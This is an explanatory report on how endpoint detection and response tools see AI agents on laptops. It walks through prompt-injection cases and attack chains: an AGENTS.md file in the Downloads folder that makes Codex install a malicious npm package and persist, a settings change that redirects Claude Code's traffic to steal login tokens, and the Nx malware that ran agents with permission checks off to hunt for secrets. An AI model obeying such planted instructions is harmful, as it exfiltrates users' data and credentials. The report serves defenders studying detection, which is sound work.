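# Endpoint detection and response for AI agents that use a computer on a user's behalf

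## What endpoint security watches and what an AI agent does on a laptop

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what happens on laptops and servers, flags activity that looks like an attack, and lets defenders act on the machine remotely. An endpoint is any device that people or programs work on, and here it is mostly a laptop. Those laptops now also run AI agents, in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, and ordinary software carries it out under the user's account. EDR's designers were looking for malicious programs and human intruders, and an agent is neither. But an attacker who changes an agent's goal can work through a legitimate, already installed program that has an employee's access, without using any malware.

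### Where the events come from

An EDR product has software on each device, called the sensor, and a management console elsewhere. According to the analyst firm KuppingerCole, the sensor looks for signs of attack, and the console collects the sensor's data, produces alerts and supports investigations.

The sensor monitors the requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, so it does not depend on programs to report their own behaviour. A program has to make these requests, known as system calls, to start another program, open a file or reach the network. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, monitored them on Linux with eBPF, a facility for running small observer programs inside the kernel.

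Sysmon, an event recorder that Microsoft now builds into Windows, gives a good public picture of what comes out. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*, a process-start event holds the full command line, the program's parent (whatever started it) and a cryptographic fingerprint of the program file. Other events cover:

- files that a program creates or deletes
- changes to the registry, the Windows settings database, where software can arrange to start again at every login
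- DNS queries, which turn a name such as a website's into a network address
- network connections, with addresses and ports (off by default, because there are so many)

Joining each process to its parent gives the process tree, the record of which program started which.

Sysmon has no event for a program simply reading a file, and commercial sensors often have the same gap. According to Trend Micro, its Windows sensor records file creation, modification and renaming by default, but records file opening only if an administrator turns on "hypersensitive mode". The gap exists because file reads are so frequent. Phorion, a security company, calls file access one of the noisiest categories of event and says most vendors avoid it entirely. Phorion has an interest in saying so, because its own sensor records file access, but Trend Micro's defaults fit the description. The gap is tolerable for malware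 hunting, because malware usually has to start or write something, but it matters more for an agent, which can spend most of its time reading files.

### From events to an alert

The simplest kind of rule checks one event at a time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares several detection methods, the oldest of which is a set of 29 such rules. One fires when a program runs from the Downloads folder, another when someone plugs in a USB drive. These rules take about a microsecond per event, but they don't consider earlier events, so they miss anything that is abnormal only in context.

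A sequence of events carries much more information than a single event. Suppose Word starts PowerShell, a Windows command interpreter. The PowerShell process then looks up a domain that no machine in the company has contacted before, connects to it, writes a new program to disk and adds a registry entry that will run the program at every login. Administrators do each of these things in ordinary work, except perhaps the first. A rule that detects the combination stores the identifier of the PowerShell process (Sysmon gives every process a globally unique one), checks later events for the same identifier, and raises an alert if all the conditions are met within, say, five minutes.

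Products differ in where they run their detection rules. *Extending Detection Engineering to Digital Forensics* (2026) describes the traditional arrangement, in which devices forward their events with little filtering to a central system that runs the rules. Other products run the rules on the device and forward only the events that match. This greatly reduces the volume of data sent, but events that match no rule stay on the laptop and may be gone if an investigator wants them a week later.

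Either way, the alert goes to a person. In Wazuh, an open-source platform that *From Noise to Signal* (2026) uses as its example, a central manager decodes incoming events and tests them against its rules, and the resulting alerts appear on a dashboard. An analyst who opens one typically sees the device, the user, the rule that fired and the process tree around the suspicious event, and can search for other events nearby. If the activity looks bad, the analyst can respond remotely. The options listed in Tenable's *Endpoint detection and response (EDR)* include isolating the device, killing a process and pulling forensic data.

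In July 2013, Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, settled on the name "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" for tools that several companies were already selling. He chose "Threat" because it covered more than malware, but the industry had dropped the word by 2015.

Extended detection and response (XDR) does the same work across devices, accounts, email, network and cloud services together. The security company Palo Alto Networks says in *XDR Gains Traction as Customers, Analysts, Vendors Embrace New Category* (2019) that its founder, Nir Zuk, called for the category in 2018 and that it shipped the first product in February 2019. An industry analyst in SiliconANGLE's *What’s XDR?* (2022) also claims an early use of the term in 2018, and complains that vendors have distorted its meaning ever since. Microsoft, for example, provides searchable tables of device processes,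 files and connections alongside others for email, sign-ins and cloud applications, so an analyst can check whether the account behind a strange process also sent a strange email a minute later.

### What an agent does, step by step

A chatbot produces text. An agent wraps the same kind of model in a loop, and Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes that loop apart for Codex, OpenAI's software agent:

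1. **Request.** The user types a task. The agent program combines it with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the current folder, and sends the whole text to the model, which normally runs on the provider's servers.
2. **Model output.** The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for a single action. In Bolin's example the call names the tool "shell" and the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file.
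3. **Execution.** The agent program runs the command on the laptop. The model itself has touched nothing.
4. **Result.** The agent program appends the command's output to the text it sent before.
5. **Next step.** The lengthened text goes back to the model, which chooses again. The loop stops when the model's output contains no tool call.

The file's contents have now gone to the provider, in the same text as the user's request.

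In a longer example from Anthropic, a user asks its agent, Claude Code, to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the test suite, reads two source files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. A sensor with ordinary settings would record the two test runs as process starts and the edit as a file modification. It could easily miss the file reads, because Claude Code has a separate tool for reading files and does not need to start a command.

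Hernández and Lo Prete, of the monitoring company Sysdig, recorded a session in which a coding agent completed its loop five times in ten seconds. The kernel handled 64 requests to run a program in that session, but the developer saw one response.

An agent can use tools that its maker didn't supply. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. Bolin's example is a tool for weather forecasts, but a company is more likely to want the agent to have access to its mail, calendar or customer database. Canale and Soulis explain in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) that the agent often launches the server itself as a local process, which runs with the user's permissions. They also cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half of the developers had at least one MCP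 server installed.

### Capturing, summarising and acting

People use "AI on the laptop" for at least three different things, and each leaves a different trail.

Capturing software makes a record as the user works. Microsoft's Recall stores snapshots of the screen for the user to search later, and meeting assistants such as Otter record and transcribe calls. Most of this software doesn't need an agent loop. It writes steadily to its own store, and the main danger is that someone could steal the data kept there.

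Summarising means reading files or mail and producing text from them. Desktop assistants such as ChatGPT Desktop and Claude Desktop do this, as does Microsoft 365 Copilot for mail and documents. Summarising doesn't have to change anything on the machine, but the software takes in a lot of text that other people wrote.

An AI agent acts on a laptop by running commands, clicking and sending messages. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot CLI and Cursor do this for programmers, while OpenClaw and the Cowork mode of Claude Desktop do it for more general work. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) groups OpenClaw with the "autonomous platforms".

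An assistant can easily move from the second kind to the third, because the difference depends on the tools someone has connected and hardly at all on the product's name. A summarising assistant becomes an acting one when its user adds a mail server. Usage seems to be moving toward the third kind. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, in which the share of use going to tools that change something in the world rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

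The best first-hand adoption figure is for Codex. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026. About a fifth of them, roughly a million people, were knowledge workers outside software development, who mostly made documents such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts. 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese retelling of interviews with the Codex team, puts Codex and ChatGPT Work together above 40 million weekly users by October. That figure is second-hand and includes another product, so the increase is not growth in Codex alone. Neither figure shows how many laptops run an agent, because some agents run entirely in the cloud and leave no trace on the user's machine. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of more than 30,000 developers, which Canale and Soulis cite, 66% named Claude Code among coding agents, ahead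 of GitHub Copilot at 59%.

### One harmless request

Suppose an employee uses a desktop agent that has its own file-reading tool and a local MCP server for company mail. The employee types "summarise the invoices in this folder and email the total". The laptop runs a sensor with settings like Trend Micro's standard ones.

| Step | What the sensor records | What it does not record |
|---|---|---|
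| The agent starts and launches the mail server | Two process starts, with command lines and the link between them | What the mail tools are able to do |
| The agent sends the request to the model | A DNS query and a connection to the model provider | The request, which travels encrypted |
| The agent reads each invoice | Usually nothing | Which files it opened, and what they contain |
| The agent sends the invoice text to the model | Often nothing new, as the connection is already open | That the invoices have left the laptop |
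| The mail server sends the total | A connection to the mail service | Recipient, subject, text and attachments |
| The agent reports that it has finished | Nothing | The answer |

Even this sparse record varies with the tool the model picks. If the model had read the invoices with a shell command, as in Bolin's example, each read might have appeared as a process start with the file's name in the command line. The same request from the same employee can therefore leave a dozen informative events one day and none the next.

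XDR adds the mail system's record of the message, with its sender, recipient and any attachment. That record shows the employee as the sender, just as it would if the employee had typed the email by hand. Many agents log the steps in between, which these records lack, in a session log of prompts, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes such a log as a plain text file in the user's home folder. An EDR sensor does not collect the agent's log unless someone arranges for it.

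Suppose one of the invoices comes from a stranger and contains a passage written for the agent. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. It works because the model receives the user's request and the content as one body of text, and current models can't reliably separate instructions from data.

Bolin describes how Codex partly separates the messages in its prompt by labeling each with a role, such as "developer" or "user", that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But these labels don't guarantee that the model will ignore an attacker's text, and the attacker needs to succeed only occasionally. An invoice is just one of many ways such text can reach an agent.

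If the injected passage persuades the agent to mail the whole folder to the stranger, the sensor's record looks almost the same. It shows the same two processes, provider and mail service, with more data sent over the connection. The mail system records an unfamiliar recipient and some attachments, which is a useful clue, but it records the same thing whenever the employee sends files to a new supplier.

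Hernández and Lo Prete are right that a manipulated agent must still make system calls to do any damage. Their rules flag unusual calls, such as an agent reading a file of stored passwords, but an agent that reads invoices after being asked to does not stand out.

### Two assumptions that stop holding

EDR has long relied on known programs behaving in known ways. The rule about Word and PowerShell works because Word has hardly any reason to start PowerShell, but a coding agent starts command interpreters all day. Hernández and Lo Prete write that an agent's behaviour comes from its prompt rather than its code, and that the prompt changes with every interaction, which is why they compare agents to interactive users.

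The assumption was never perfect. PowerShell does whatever its user types, so defenders look at which program started it. That check is much weaker for agents, because the parent process is the agent whether the activity is legitimate or malicious. Hernández and Lo Prete report that many existing detections still apply to agents without modification, including those for privilege escalation and for reverse shells (connections that give an outsider a command line). Almost no legitimate task requires a reverse shell, whoever asked for it. Many other actions are harder to judge because they can be routine in one session and part of a theft in another.

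Some vendors make a much stronger claim. Alspach (2026), in *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, quotes the security company's product chief as saying of activity inside agent platforms that "you can’t actually see them with traditional EDRs". SentinelOne had unveiled a product for this problem the week before. The claim is too broad, because the commands an agent runs, the files it writes and the connections it opens are ordinary system events. It is closer to the truth for agents that work inside a virtual machine on the laptop. Canale and Soulis's own detector missed agents in WSL 2, a Linux environment that Windows runs in a virtual machine. Corde's better point is that defenders need to connect the initial prompt with the actions that followed, and a conventional sensor does not capture the prompt.

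The other assumption is that **activity under a user's account reflects that user's intention**. When this assumption fails, defenders normally suspect a stolen password, which tends to come with other warning signs, such as a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, a new device, or a burst of work at three in the morning. A redirected agent shows none of these signs. It runs on the employee's own laptop, in a session the employee opened on purpose. Shteinberg notes that it looks like any other process to most security teams.

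The agent also has the employee's access. Anthropic describes Claude Code as able to run any command the user could. Shteinberg gives the example of a ChatGPT Desktop agent on a machine tied to a single Amazon cloud account. The agent had no cloud permissions of its own, but through that account it could reach stored data, running servers and an encryption key. Giving agents separate accounts would let an analyst distinguish their actions from the employee's, but it would not show whose instructions an agent was following.

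## How attackers redirect an agent that is already installed

To redirect an agent, an attacker has to get it to read text that the model will act on. The attacker may start with control of only a web page, an email, a file in a shared code project or a package that the agent might install. Usually the attacker has no password, no access to the laptop and no influence over the model or the company that runs it.

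An attacker who redirects an installed agent doesn't need to obtain access separately, because the agent already works with the user's access. The possible loss therefore depends mainly on what the user can reach. A crude attack on an administrator's agent can do more harm than a sophisticated attack on an intern's.

An attack succeeds only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the action gets past any approval prompt or block. Attacks fail at each stage, and a published success rate often covers only one of them.

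### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its permissions. Norm Hardy, a programmer, named the problem in 1988 after an incident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. A user with no access to those records asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file as the output file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Nobody had broken an access rule, because the compiler was allowed to write to the folder and any user could name an output file.

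Hardy's remedy was to attach a permission to each request, so that the compiler could write a user's output only where that user could write. This is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler could identify which file name came from the user, but a model often can't identify whose request it is following. The agent also acts with the user's own rights, so an attacker's request passes a permission check.

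Attackers have four main routes to an installed agent, and they differ a good deal in what a sensor can record.

| Route | What the attacker has to control | What a sensor is likely to record first |
|---|---|---|
| Content the agent reads | A web page, message, document or reply from a service | The agent's next action, if it starts a program or writes a file |
| Instruction files the agent follows | A file in a folder where someone starts the agent | The file's arrival on disk |
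| Plugins, skills, extensions and MCP servers | An add-on that the user installs or updates | The installation, then any program the add-on starts |
| Malware already on the machine | A program running under the user's account | The malware itself, then the agent it starts |

### Content the agent reads

The hidden passage in an invoice is an example of this route, but the content can also come from a company the user already deals with. In early December 2026 it came from Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer's report that calls to several services began to fail after about an hour of normal use of the company's official command-line tool. Instead of an answer, some calls returned 7,153 bytes of English text containing a request that the agent send back the computer's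 login name, the user's Git email address, the public IP address, and the agent's model, task and instructions.

The developer suspected that the tool had been tampered with, so he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate. The certificate was valid for Alibaba Cloud's domain. The text appeared only when a request carried the exact string that identifies the official tool. Both findings suggest that the text came from the service itself, but they come from one person's machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour.

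Alibaba Cloud then confirmed it, describing the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse. The company said it would stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but a single request also produced the text. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data.

Whatever the motive, this was real injection against real users. The usual advice about untrusted websites would not have prevented it, because the user had chosen the service, and the tool and the connection were genuine. A sensor would have recorded the tool starting and connecting to a familiar provider, exactly as it had during the hour of normal use. If the agent had complied, the sensor might also have recorded a few commands to look up the user's details and then a connection to a new address, but by then the data would have been leaving.

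Content can redirect an agent without containing a hostile instruction. Many websites publish files named llms.txt that describe the site for AI readers. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) relays an experiment in which an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. The startup found 8,265 such files, and 120 of them, each on a different site, pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

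Anyone could have claimed those names. As a demonstration, the researchers claimed a handful and published packages that only contacted their server when a machine ran them. The first contact came within an hour, from a machine that belonged to someone else. A sensor has a better chance here than in the Alibaba case, because installing a package normally starts a package manager with the package's name in the command line. The sensor would still have to distinguish that installation from legitimate ones.

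### How often injection succeeds

Developers measure how vulnerable a model is to prompt injection by planting instructions in content it reads and counting how often it acts on them. The resulting rate means little unless readers know how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the developer's extra safeguards, such as filters around the model, were on.

For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *Prompt Injection Robustness* collects figures from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the developer's own report on a model's tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. The attacker gets one attempt:

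| Model | With extended thinking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |

In a separate test of browser use with safeguards off, one attack in 148 succeeded against Mythos Preview. The improvement over Opus 4.6 was roughly fortyfold in the computer-use test. A company's exposure therefore depends heavily on which model each agent runs, and an agent set up last winter may still be using an old one.

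Attackers succeed more often when they can keep trying. The same notes give results for 14 models on ART, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded in 0.6% of cases after one attempt and 4.8% after a hundred, while the worst result, for a Gemini model, was 75.6% after a hundred. If each attempt on Mythos Preview had independently had a 0.6% chance of success, the figure after a hundred would have been about 45%. The much lower actual figure suggests that repeated attempts eventually succeed in a small number of situations and fail in most others.

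Progress since April has been uneven. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety tests, so it did not improve on the April model in that area. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's reading of the same card, gives an attack success rate in coding work of 0.41% against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, using attacks that adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario.

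The Norwegian research institute Simula argues in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that the card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Simula also finds similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. These findings don't contradict the more favorable account, because a model can set a record on one benchmark and do worse than its predecessor on another.

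*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the next card, reports better resistance to injected content. Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also describes agent tests run without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, and warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

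Even a 0.4% success rate matters to an attacker who doesn't care which agent responds. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned page and the benchmark rate held, about 40 would act on it. The real rate may differ because attackers choose their own targets and wording. The tests also mostly cover text that a model should ignore, but agents read some files for instructions they are supposed to follow.

### Instruction files and the Downloads folder

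Coding agents look for standing instructions in the folder where someone starts them. Codex, Cursor and several others read a file called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), since September Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md. A developer might use the file to name the project's test command or set code formatting rules. An attacker who can write to it doesn't need to disguise text as a message from the user, because the agent treats the whole file as working instructions.

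On 22 October 2026, Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, reported in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it had found a malicious file of this kind on a customer's computer. The report begins with an alert that the company's software had stopped a coding agent mid-session from installing `function-color`, a package on npm, the public library of JavaScript code. Other researchers had already tied the package to a malware campaign that went unnoticed for about two years.

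After the company blocked a known malicious package, two of its researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, traced the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file that nobody at the customer had put in the customer's Downloads folder.

The file was 13 KB long and read like ordinary engineering guidelines, with the attack near the end. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that the length and the dull tone helped, because the agent refuses a short request to install the package. When the researchers ran the file themselves, the attack went as follows:

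1. **Start.** Someone opens Codex in the Downloads folder and gives it any task. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in folders it trusts, but Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there.
2. **Reading.** Codex loads the file before it begins the task.
3. **Settings.** Codex adds an entry to its own settings, which registers a new local tool server.
4. **Installation.** The command behind that entry installs the malicious package.
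5. **Persistence.** The settings cover the whole computer, so every later Codex session runs the command again, whatever folder the user is in.

On the customer's machine, Forever blocked the installation and none of the package's code ran.

An ordinary sensor would normally log the creation of the file, the change to Codex's settings, and then the start of the package manager. It would probably not log Codex reading the file, which is when the agent's goal changed. Of the logged events, only the installation matched a list of known threats, and only because other researchers had already identified the package. If the package had been new, the log would have shown a coding agent installing a dependency, which is routine.

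NVIDIA recommends using endpoint security tools to protect the integrity of AGENTS.md files. That would raise the alarm earlier, when the file arrives and before any agent has read it.

#### What the firm's tests showed

Forever reports that Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Most of those runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The 90% figure therefore measures how often Codex followed the instructions, and is weak evidence of what the malware would have done next.

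David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that the install command relied on a macOS facility, while the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows. The attacker may have misunderstood the payload or planned to change it later. The route is no less worrying either way, because the attacker could have used any other package.

The researchers wrote their own file for Claude Code because the one they had found targeted Codex. It called for a small change to the agent's settings that would send its requests to their server instead of Anthropic's. Each request carries the user's login token, so the server's owner could take over the account. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses one that looks wrong, but it complied about half the time.

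*AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) explains that the attacker's server could then answer in place of the model and send commands for the agent to run. One good clue for a sensor is that the agent's traffic suddenly goes to an address that doesn't belong to its provider.

The two percentages aren't a fair comparison of the products, because one comes from an attacker's file and the other from a file the researchers wrote with a different aim. Both are still far above the benchmark rates for injected content, probably because agents give an instruction file more authority than a web page.

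#### What stayed unknown

Forever never established how the file reached the customer. Its researchers suspect that a web page saved it to the Downloads folder without a click. They built a page that can do this with a file named AGENTS.md, but nothing connects that page to the customer's machine. According to David, the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking by default, though they showed a download notification, while Brave asked first. The attack also works only if someone later starts an agent in the Downloads folder.

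Forever says this is common. By its count, about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder, and Claude Code alone accounted for more than 1,300 sessions there. These figures cover only Forever's own customers and come from a publication that KIberblick fairly calls partly an advertisement. The evidence supports one attempted attack in the wild, which was stopped before it did damage, and a convincing set of laboratory tests.

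OpenAI and Anthropic could make their agents ask the user before following an instruction file that a browser has downloaded. Windows and macOS already mark downloaded files and use the mark to hold back unfamiliar programs, and an agent could check for the same mark. This would close the path that Weizman and Samet demonstrated, though it wouldn't help with a file that arrived some other way. Weizman and Samet conclude too readily that the companies have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. Neither company has commented on the research, and both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder.

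#### Other planted files

Project folders carry similar risks, and attackers have already exploited them. fixvibecode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* retells an incident that the security company Field Effect's response team caught. A developer had copied a code project that looked legitimate, and its configuration led an agent session in Cursor to download and run AMOS, a program that steals passwords. Less than two minutes passed between the first malicious download and the theft of credentials, so an analyst who opened the alert five minutes later would have been too late to stop it.

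*The Config File Your Agent Loads Automatically Is the Next Attack Surface* (Callahan, 2026) describes a worm called Miasma that planted five files aimed at four coding agents. Callahan argues that such files defeat every defence based on inspecting prompts, because they take effect before the agent starts on the user's input. This is true of files that launch programs directly, but too strong for files like AGENTS.md, because the model still has to process their text and may refuse to follow it.

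Google Cloud gives an example of the kind that launches programs. A folder presented as a coding challenge contained a task file that could make the editor fetch and run code from the internet when someone opened the folder. Security engines failed to detect the file for several days, and Google's analysts linked it to an attacker they were already tracking. The attacker did not have to manipulate a model. Once the file took effect, a sensor could record the editor starting a command that fetched code, which is much closer to the pattern of Word starting PowerShell that EDR was built to catch.

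Two demonstrations from July 2026 show that the user may see little sign of an attack. In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, Waizman (2026) ran Codex in the mode meant for unattended jobs, and it silently carried out planted instructions before turning to the user's request. *AI Coding Agents as Attack Vector* (famesystems, 2026) describes an attack by researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team. A developer asks Claude to set up a code project that looks clean and ends up with malware. No single step looks suspicious, so a rule that checks one event at a time would not detect the attack.

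### Plugins, skills, extensions and MCP servers

Some add-ons that users give their agents are just text. A skill, for example, is a package of instructions for a particular kind of task. CommonsWare's *Coding Agents and Developer Security* (2026) points out that a skill file is executable code to a coding agent, though people dismiss it as mere Markdown, a simple text format. If a bad skill leads the agent to request a destructive command, the remaining protections are any checks the agent program makes and the user's attention to the approval prompt. Much as with an AGENTS.md file, a sensor detects a text file appearing on disk and then usually nothing more until the agent acts.

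An MCP server can do more than supply text, because it is also a program. Its tool descriptions and results go into the model's prompt and can carry instructions. A server that runs locally can also read the user's files directly, without going through the model, and a sensor then records that activity under the server's process, not the agent's. The process tree is therefore more useful here than when the agent itself is redirected, provided the analyst knows which servers the user meant to install.

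Attackers can also tamper with the ordinary code in code editor extensions, as one did in October 2026. On 29 October, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, Cursor's extension marketplace supplied a tampered copy of Claude Code. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. The company's first notice named version 2.1.313, and a later one added 2.1.312, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Copies from Anthropic's own channels were unaffected.

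The tampered extension collected details such as the username, the public IP address and the email address configured in Git, and sent them to the attacker. It also tried to give the attacker lasting access to the machine over SSH, a standard protocol for remote logins. It added the attacker's key to the keys the machine accepts and installed background scripts that tried to open a tunnel to the attacker's server about once a minute.

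The most dangerous step mostly failed because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, and because the malicious code contained errors. Cursor still told affected users to treat their machines as compromised, since the key and the scripts could be present even where the tunnel was useless, and might remain after the extension was removed.

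Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, classifies the incident as a supply chain attack, one that reaches victims through their software supplier. The attacker used the popularity of Claude Code to get conventional malware installed and never needed the model to do anything. EDR should work well against this. The installation looks like a routine update, but it is followed by a new login key, a new startup item and repeated connections to an unknown server, which conventional rules are written to detect. Cursor advised companies to search their endpoint telemetry for these events.

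### Malware that gives orders to an installed agent

Malware that already runs under the user's account can start an agent and give it a task. This happened on a large scale in August 2025, when attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, on npm. A script in the package ran automatically on installation. It collected login tokens and looked for three AI command-line tools: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission checks turned off and prompted it to search the disk for files likely to hold secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded what it had gathered to public repositories it created in the victims' GitHub accounts.

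The script could already read every file that the agent could, but searching an unfamiliar disk well takes judgement. The attackers used a paragraph of English to have the victim's own agent do the search, so their package didn't need to contain search code that a malware scanner could recognise. The file reads also came from a program that the developer had installed and that the company might well have approved.

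An agent can be more useful to attackers today than it was then, because users have connected it to mail, calendars and customer databases that a script would have to break into separately. The files it stores are useful to them too. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) presents a tool that lets authorised testers map what Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI leave on a machine, and notes that a program with the user's ordinary rights can often read it. Attackers can therefore use malware to find out what an agent has been working on before they give it instructions, or to steal the records.

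A sensor is unusually well placed to detect an attack in which a malicious script starts the agent. When an attacker redirects an agent that the user opened, the process tree shows a normal start. In the Nx attack, a package manager ran an installation script that started an AI agent, which hardly any package has a reason to do. The script passed its prompt to the agent on the command line, so a sensor that records full command lines could capture both the attacker's instructions and the switch that turned off the permission checks. Detection is harder at companies whose own automation starts agents from scripts in the same unattended mode, because the command line may differ from an attack only in what the prompt asks for.

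## Finding the agents on every machine

A rule that catches the Nx attack has to identify the program started by the installation script as an AI agent, because such scripts routinely start other programs. A company that reads Cursor's warning about the tampered Claude Code extension needs to know which laptops have the extension and which version each one has. Both tasks require an inventory of which agents run on which machines and for whom.

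Few companies seem to have a complete list of the agents on their machines. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of customers who use its discovery product, which found that security teams knew about roughly a third of the AI software in their organisations. The vendor benefits from a low figure, but employees do hide their use of AI. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used it.

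Agents could also widen the gap, because they write scripts and set up tools that nobody approved, and some of those tools are agents themselves. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next:

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(this month) + ρA

Here δ is the share of tools the company retires each month, φ is the share that are agents, σ is the number of new tools each of those agents creates each month, and ρA is the number employees create with the agents they use. If σφ exceeds δ, the total grows exponentially, even with a fixed number of employees. For example, if a tenth of the tools are agents and each creates one tool a month, the company has to retire more than 10% of its unapproved tools every month to keep up. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that nobody has measured σ, so the model doesn't show that any company is in this position. An inventory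 matters in this model because a company can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found.

### Why a list of products is not enough

EDR products often include a software inventory, which they build from the registry and the disk and refresh every few hours. The inventory will list Claude Code or Cursor. But a few dozen lines of Python can run the whole agent loop, and because such a script has no installer, the inventory lists only Python.

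Network records have different gaps. A company's web proxy can record a connection to a model provider, but not which program opened it. The proxy misses laptops outside the company network, and a model that runs on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic.

Canale and Soulis sort the possible evidence on a Windows laptop into six layers. They compared Claude Code with a short Python agent of their own on the same machine:

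| Layer | What it includes | Claude Code | Home-made agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identity | Program name, file path, publisher's signature | `claude.exe`, in its usual location | Nothing specific, only `python.exe` |
| Runtime structure | Parent and child processes, command lines, loaded code | Ran two command interpreters | Ran one command interpreter |
| Network | Connections and the service at the other end | Connected to Anthropic's API | Connected to Anthropic's API |
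| Installation | Installed programs, editor extensions, packages | Editor extension, npm package, launcher script | Nothing |
| Configuration | Settings folders, MCP servers, address of the model service | Settings and data folders | Nothing |
| History | Windows' traces of past programs, dates on history folders | Recent activity in its project history | Nothing |

Most of the evidence for Claude Code remains after the program closes, so a later scan would still find it. The Python agent's two traces, the command interpreter and the connection to a model, disappear when the script stops. Canale and Soulis write that removing either trace leaves nothing, which is a slight overstatement. Without the command interpreter, the connection would still show that a Python program was communicating with a model, but not that the program could act.

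### Behavioural twins

If a script has no product name, the natural alternative is to look for what it does. An agent keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, which sounds distinctive. Canale and Soulis argue that it isn't:

1. **Two kinds of evidence.** Whatever a sensor can observe about a running program is either identity or behaviour. Identity means anything that names a product or a service, such as a publisher, a host name or a network address. Behaviour is everything else, including the shape of the process tree and the number and timing of connections.
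2. **Twins exist.** Take an agent that polls a model service and passes commands to a command interpreter. Point the same program at a public index of software packages, and it becomes an ordinary automation script with the same behaviour and a different identity.
3. **Same input, same answer.** A detector that uses only behaviour receives identical evidence about both programs. If a is the agent, b its twin and β their behaviour, then β(a) = β(b), and any function of β gives the same result for both.
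4. **Conclusion.** The detector either misses the agent or flags the harmless script.

Step 3 can't be wrong, so the argument depends on step 2. A fair objection is that real programs rarely match so exactly. A model's answer arrives in a stream of small pieces, and the agent's next command follows soon after the last one, whereas a package index returns a file. A detector that measured this timing might tell the two apart without relying on any name. Canale and Soulis accept this objection and limit their claim to rules based on the process tree and the presence of connections.

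The limited claim still matters because programs that behave much like agents are common on developers' machines. For example, developers often run `npm install`, which downloads packages over an encrypted connection and starts a command interpreter to run the packages' installation scripts.

#### What would break the tie

The easiest additional evidence to collect is the name of the remote service. Using it requires a catalogue of model services that someone keeps current. The one Canale and Soulis built has 184 entries, from large providers to resellers that offer many companies' models through a single address. This method fails if the agent reaches its model through a relay on an unlisted domain.

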